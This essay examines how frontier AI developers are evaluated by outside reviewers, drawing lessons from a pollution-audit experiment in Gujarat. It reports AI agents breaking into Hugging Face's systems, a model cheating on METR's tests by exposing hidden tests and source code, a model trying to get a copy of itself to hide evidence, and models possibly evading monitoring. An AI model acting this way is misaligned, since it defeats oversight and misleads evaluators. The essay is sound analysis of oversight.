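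In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk of an earlier model, Fable 5, as "very low". By September, Anthropic called the risk "low", although the newest model had the best scores yet. The higher risk rating and the better scores could both be right, because a better-behaved model can still be more dangerous if it is more capable or has more freedom to act. But a customer who reads only the launch announcement learns about the scores and not the change in wording.

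| Finding | Who tested it | What remains Anthropic's word | Access that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sustained doubling of research speed | Anthropic; METR, on five tasks | The measured pace and how much of it is due to AI | Internal measures, staff and computing records, interviews |
| CB-1 but not CB-2 | Anthropic, in the evidence it cites | Which weaknesses disqualify a model, and that they remain | A version without safeguards, outside biologists, the list of weaknesses |
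| Low risk from misalignment | Anthropic, in the evidence it cites | Nearly all of it, including how well its tests reveal hidden behaviour | Internals, training and monitoring records, freedom to design new tests |

The speed-up finding has some outside support, at AAL-1 or a little below. The other two, as Anthropic presents them, are self-assessments, though detailed enough for critics to dispute. Anthropic also publishes results that don't flatter it. For example, it reports that Opus 5.5, working as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it compared. That is a reason to think the company isn't simply picking its best numbers, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic has missed any dangers.

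### When one test gives three answers

Outside testing doesn't always settle a claim, even when the evaluator gets good access. OpenAI gave METR two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, one without safeguards, and let METR read the model's unedited reasoning. METR (2026) then tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

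GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
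|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The lowest of the three figures puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR said none of the three was a robust measurement.

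Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a flaw. Counting them as failures can make the model look weaker than it is, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with skills it never showed, although finding hidden source code is also a skill, and a worrying one. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the range is almost 900 times the lower end.

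METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach the highest threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on the general trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on the company's word, and a reader who knows only that METR "evaluated the model" wouldn't realize that.

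METR found OpenAI's reports of cheating by its models reassuring, because a company that catches and shares obvious misconduct would probably also catch something worse. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It had seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about being in a test, and OpenAI had reported a case in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

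A fall in the number of detected incidents is hard to interpret because the models may have become better at hiding them. Suppose a company detects 80 incidents one year and 20 the next. If it catches 80 per cent of incidents in both years, the true number fell from 100 to 25. If the models got better at hiding and the company now catches only 20 per cent, the true number is still 100. The same doubt applies to Opus 5.5's record scores on Anthropic's audit, especially since Transluce found that models change their behaviour depending on who they think is asking.

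A company could reduce doubt about its monitoring by planting known cases of misconduct in its records and counting how many the monitoring finds, as the *BMJ*'s researchers did with errors in papers. Models might still hide misconduct in ways the planted cases don't imitate. METR says ordinary tests before release can't rule out better-hidden misconduct, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

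METR did the June evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve what it published. Both sides understood informally that the review was only meant to catch secrets, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight.

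### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outsiders, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigate how the agents had behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), sets out the terms of the investigation in enough detail to show how useful such access is.

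The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out the four questions a customer would probably ask first: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned remedies would help.

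The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They received records of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it.

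OpenAI planned a two-day visit. It had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so agents that had behaved differently might not have appeared. In their draft reports, the investigators pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. The investigators also corrected mistakes on the later visits. For example, they learned on the third visit that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. A reviewer limited to one two-day visit would publish that kind of error.

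| Question | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | About 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack |
| Did the records cover most of what happened? | Yes. They traced a random sample of 100 messages to the transcripts and estimated that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board |
| Had OpenAI removed anything from the transcripts? | They saw no sign of it but relied on OpenAI's statement |
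| Had agents altered the message records? | Probably not, but agents had gained administrator rights before OpenAI copied the records |
| Was 26 June the first time a model gained such rights? | OpenAI's word; outside the agreed scope |
| Will OpenAI's remedies work? | Outside the agreed scope |

The second row is the most useful precedent. The investigators checked whether the data were complete by picking messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. Any reviewer with two overlapping sets of records can do the same.

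Reading the transcripts was harder, since many ran to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, checked what they could and warned that they had probably missed some of its errors. This was awkward because Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol itself accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity in the incident. It would have been sensible to check the main findings with another developer's model, if OpenAI had allowed one to read its records.

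OpenAI could redact any private information. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations in the public version, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They also stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. This is good practice because readers can't otherwise tell a harmless redaction from one that changes the result. Wijk and colleagues admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

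The investigation doesn't fit neatly into the AAL scheme. It took six days, less than an AAL-1 audit takes, and covered a single incident, but it had access to 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning, well beyond what AAL-1 requires. Any single level would mislead readers. Grading each question separately would be more useful, and would show strong support for the number of agents and none for the remedies.

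OpenAI published its own report on the incident, which drew partly on the investigators' work, so matching conclusions in the two accounts may not have been reached independently. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and their agreement didn't cover checking it, so their investigation doesn't confirm claims that appear only in that report.

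## Choosing, paying and protecting independent reviewers

OpenAI chose which transcripts the Hugging Face investigators saw first, and it could remove private information from their public report. Companies that invite reviewers usually have similar powers. The best evidence on how much such arrangements affect reviewers' reports comes from an experiment with factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

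Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and sends the report to the plant and the state regulator.

The system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed scientific degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The paper estimates the true cost for a typical textile plant at about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

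In two industrial regions, the two-year experiment covered all 473 plants that needed an audit from a private firm. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays what the two agree | A central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) |
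| Rechecks | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20 per cent of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges unannounced to a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors had wrongly reported pollution below the legal limit in 29 per cent of cases. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Auditors in the new system falsely reported compliance 80 per cent less often, in about 6 per cent of cases.

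Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, worked in both systems at the same time. The improvement also appeared when the researchers compared the same firm's work in each system, so it wasn't simply a result of the new rules attracting more honest people.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts. They risked the most from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for those far over the limit.

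Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support each other. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still invent readings, and one who is checked but needs the plant to rehire him still has a reason to be lenient.

Their figures also suggest that money wasn't the auditors' only motive. Doing the work properly cost an auditor roughly 26,000 rupees more per audit, but the new system paid only 21,000 more. The gap between the best and worst pay in the second year, 17,500 rupees, was also less than that extra cost. Auditors may have worried about losing their certificates or their place in the scheme, although the researchers found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped too.

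Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other sectors, and AI differs in important ways. A college could repeat a pollution reading ten days later by the same method, whereas METR got three very different time horizons from one set of attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, but only a handful of organisations can test the most capable AI models. Still, under Gujarat's old system the audited company picked its auditor and agreed the terms, which looks a lot like the system AI companies have begun to build.

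### What the AI companies agreed to in autumn 2026

In September, Amodei called for AI companies to admit teams of outside evaluators with "employee-like access" who could check whether a company kept to its safety practices and commitments (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Neither pledge settled who would pay the evaluators or what they could publish.

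The White House accord, which six companies signed later that month, also left these questions open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but readers can check her claim against the accord, which is only a page long.

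Anthropic announced in September that staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values, according to CNBC (2026). Anthropic has since said that it is also giving a team from METR employee-like access and is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

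More detail is available on OpenAI's agreements with four organisations, announced in November. Two of the evaluators published their own accounts, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and thezvi quotes the terms of the other agreements.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months looking for signs that models work against their developers' intentions | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to |
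| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Studies the internals of models to help monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

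Altman had pledged the same access an employee has, but Transluce states that its own access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027, with broader access.

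Short pilots with narrow tasks are a sensible way to start. The more serious gap, which thezvi points out, is that none of the four will examine whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, although Amodei gave that as a main purpose of embedded evaluators. The yearly review that Anthropic once promised had the opposite gap, because it covered only procedure, and a customer would want both kinds of check.

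Transluce's agreement includes a term worth copying, which is that Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI can still refuse requests, but its refusals will be public.

### Who should pay

The simplest arrangement is for the company to pay reviewers directly. The company creates the risk, so it is fair that it pays, and the work can start at once. Anthropic said it funded Accenture directly because the work was urgent, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that auditors paid this way may wonder whether they will lose business if they write an unfavourable report.

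Pooled funding reduces that worry. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from each of five AI companies. If one objects to a report and leaves, the evaluator loses a fifth of its income. If all five instead pay into a fund that gives the evaluator $10 million a year whatever it reports, one company can't reduce that income by dropping the evaluator, though it could still leave the fund unless a law requires it to contribute. The companies could also agree to fund only light testing, so they shouldn't control the fund's board.

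Government funding would make evaluators fully independent of the companies, but governments have interests too. NIST trusted another government agency, the NSA, on Dual EC. A government that wants AI to develop quickly might cut the budget of an institute that repeatedly finds reasons to slow down. According to CNBC, President Trump recently praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

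METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs at least $1 million, so $71 million would pay for up to 71 audits. METR is therefore probably now limited mainly by its staff of fewer than 50.

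Refusing fees doesn't make METR fully independent of the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models and computing credits, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that disliked a report could withdraw both. METR could replace the credits with its own money, but it has no other way to get unreleased models. Its donors may also have views, since people who fund research on dangerous AI probably expect to hear about dangers.

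A pool with compulsory contributions looks like the best long-term option of these. Until one exists, a company that pays its evaluator directly could at least copy Gujarat's flat fee and pay it in full in advance, so that the report's contents don't affect the fee.

### Who should choose the reviewers

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team before the pilot starts, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Companies have good reason to screen evaluators, who hold valuable secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

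A company with a veto over reviewers can keep out a capable critic and call it a security decision. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It would be better if the company had to give a written reason for each rejection and someone outside the company decided disputes. That person could examine the security concerns in private.

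Assigning evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, would be difficult because there are so few of them and their skills differ so much. Goodfire and METR, for example, couldn't easily swap jobs. A third body could still match evaluators to tasks and change the pairings every few years. The argument against changing them is that evaluators benefit from experience. METR published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in March, May, October and November 2026, and each one must have made the next easier. The argument for changing them is that people who work closely with a client find it hard to stay impartial. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't be impartial at all.

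A reviewer's past and possible future dealings with a developer also affect its independence. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on earlier studies, including tests of training meant to stop models from scheming. That gives Apollo useful knowledge, but some of what it now assesses may build on methods the two worked on together. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI. That work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a reader shouldn't count it as an independent check.

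Elon Musk has suggested that AI companies test each other's models before release, including those of leading Chinese companies. The companies would have a motive to find faults, as a competitor's engineer does on a standards committee, but they would also learn each other's secrets.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

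Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any company secrets.

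OpenAI rejected this account. Its research leaders wrote, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. The leaders added that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their open letter, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

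Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private, while the three people it dismissed have an interest in how others see their dismissal. Both sides could be partly right, since someone whose job is to explain a company to its evaluators may not know exactly what the company allows.

Balesni and Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI hasn't ended the relationship. In late October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee ran the test and found several new vulnerabilities. In November OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors. The agreed scope is narrower than METR wanted, though it isn't known whether the dismissals affected it.

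The dismissals could make other employees cautious, whatever the reason for them. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's evaluators, Apollo's terms require the evaluators to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. An engineer who knows about a hidden problem would therefore have to identify herself to the company before she could explain it to the evaluators.

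Apollo can't publish information from employee discussions, even approved ones, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule, because employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip. In practice, though, the rule makes interviews useful mainly for finding out which records to ask for, so access to those records becomes more important.

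Employees should not have complete immunity for anything they tell an evaluator, because a company must be able to dismiss someone who gives away secrets for reasons unrelated to the evaluation. A written list of what each contact person may share would prevent some disputes. Employees could also have a confidential way to reach evaluators, and an outsider could examine the evidence before a company dismisses anyone over contact with an evaluator. Korbak complained that nobody told him what he had done wrong. Such a review would have given him an explanation, even if only he and the outsider saw it.

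### Who edits the report

Evaluators and companies often disagree about what to publish. Companies sometimes have good reason to withhold details, since step-by-step instructions for breaking a model's safeguards would help attackers. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Allowing time for repairs is normal practice for software faults, but it needs a fixed limit, because otherwise the company could delay a report by never finishing the repair.

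Companies also have self-interested reasons to want control over assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its four assessors. The suit was over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. A frank assessment could become evidence in such a case, so a company's lawyers might want to soften it even if its safety staff didn't.

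A column in the Financial Express by an adviser to large companies would let a company correct errors of fact, supply more evidence and point out information that would be dangerous to release, but the evaluator would keep control of the technical conclusions. If the two disagreed about a security risk, an independent expert would decide what to withhold. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and a note of any serious disagreement.

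Transluce's agreement with OpenAI partly protects its independence. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can see the report before release and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is allowed to tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee receives the complete version.

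The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Customers can do some testing of a released model, but they can't examine an internal one. Suppose Transluce finds that an unreleased model routinely hides its mistakes. The committee would know, but readers of the public report would see only the results for released models and might conclude that nothing was wrong. OpenAI could protect its secrets and still let Transluce publish how many internal models it examined and how many serious findings it passed on.

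METR handles secret evidence well when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR drew on a version of Anthropic's report with five passages that the public can't see, and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each place where this evidence influenced its conclusions, so readers can see which conclusions they could check themselves and which they have to take METR's word for.

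### Who checks the auditors

Governments are starting to set rules for evaluators. Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposed in June 2025 that governments license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, its chief executive, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

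In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would use verification organisations. Rubio-Licht reports that it would also require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI supports the bill, which had not become law as of October. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one bill that sets up a framework for verification organisations and another that creates a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI backed both, although OpenAI would prefer federal rules. Connecticut and Virginia have taken similar steps.

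Meanwhile, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms largely regulate themselves. An industry body would have the expertise and could start quickly. But the companies would be writing the rules for their own products, and those rules might suit large developers better than small ones.

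Many people who argue for outside evaluation would also benefit from it. Vals AI, which builds tests for AI models, has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. The American accountants' association now offers a joint product with a certification firm that tests AI agents every quarter. Fathom isn't a business, but it helped draft the FRONTIER Act, and Freedman expects an "influx of capital" into the field. Lawmakers need advice from people who know how evaluation is done, and most of those people have something to sell or an organisation to promote. Lawmakers should be wary of any rule that requires a certificate without saying what the auditor has to test.

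The regulator in Gujarat had certified every auditor, but auditors still passed plants that broke the pollution limits because the plants chose and paid them. A state register of qualified AI auditors could have the same problem if AI companies pick from the list and negotiate the fee. Desai recommends minimum qualifications and independent quality reviews, among other measures. These would help mainly if the reviewers repeat some of the auditor's tests instead of reading the paperwork.

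Rerunning a random sample of an auditor's tests is probably the easiest part of the Gujarat package to copy. Suppose an auditor reports 60 test results and has made up six of them. If a licensing body picks 12 at random and reruns them, it has about a 75 per cent chance of picking at least one invented result. The auditor doesn't know in advance which 12 it will pick, so inventing any of the 60 is a risk. A government institute would be a good choice for the reruns because, like the engineering colleges, it doesn't compete for the same clients. The method works for results that a second team can reproduce, such as how often a filter blocks a harmful request, but not for an overall judgement that risk is low.

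Somebody must also be able to act on accurate reports. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group in Washington, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators can't change what companies do without other tools, including mandatory repairs. The regulator in Gujarat could cut off a plant's electricity, but the White House accord gives nobody a comparable power.
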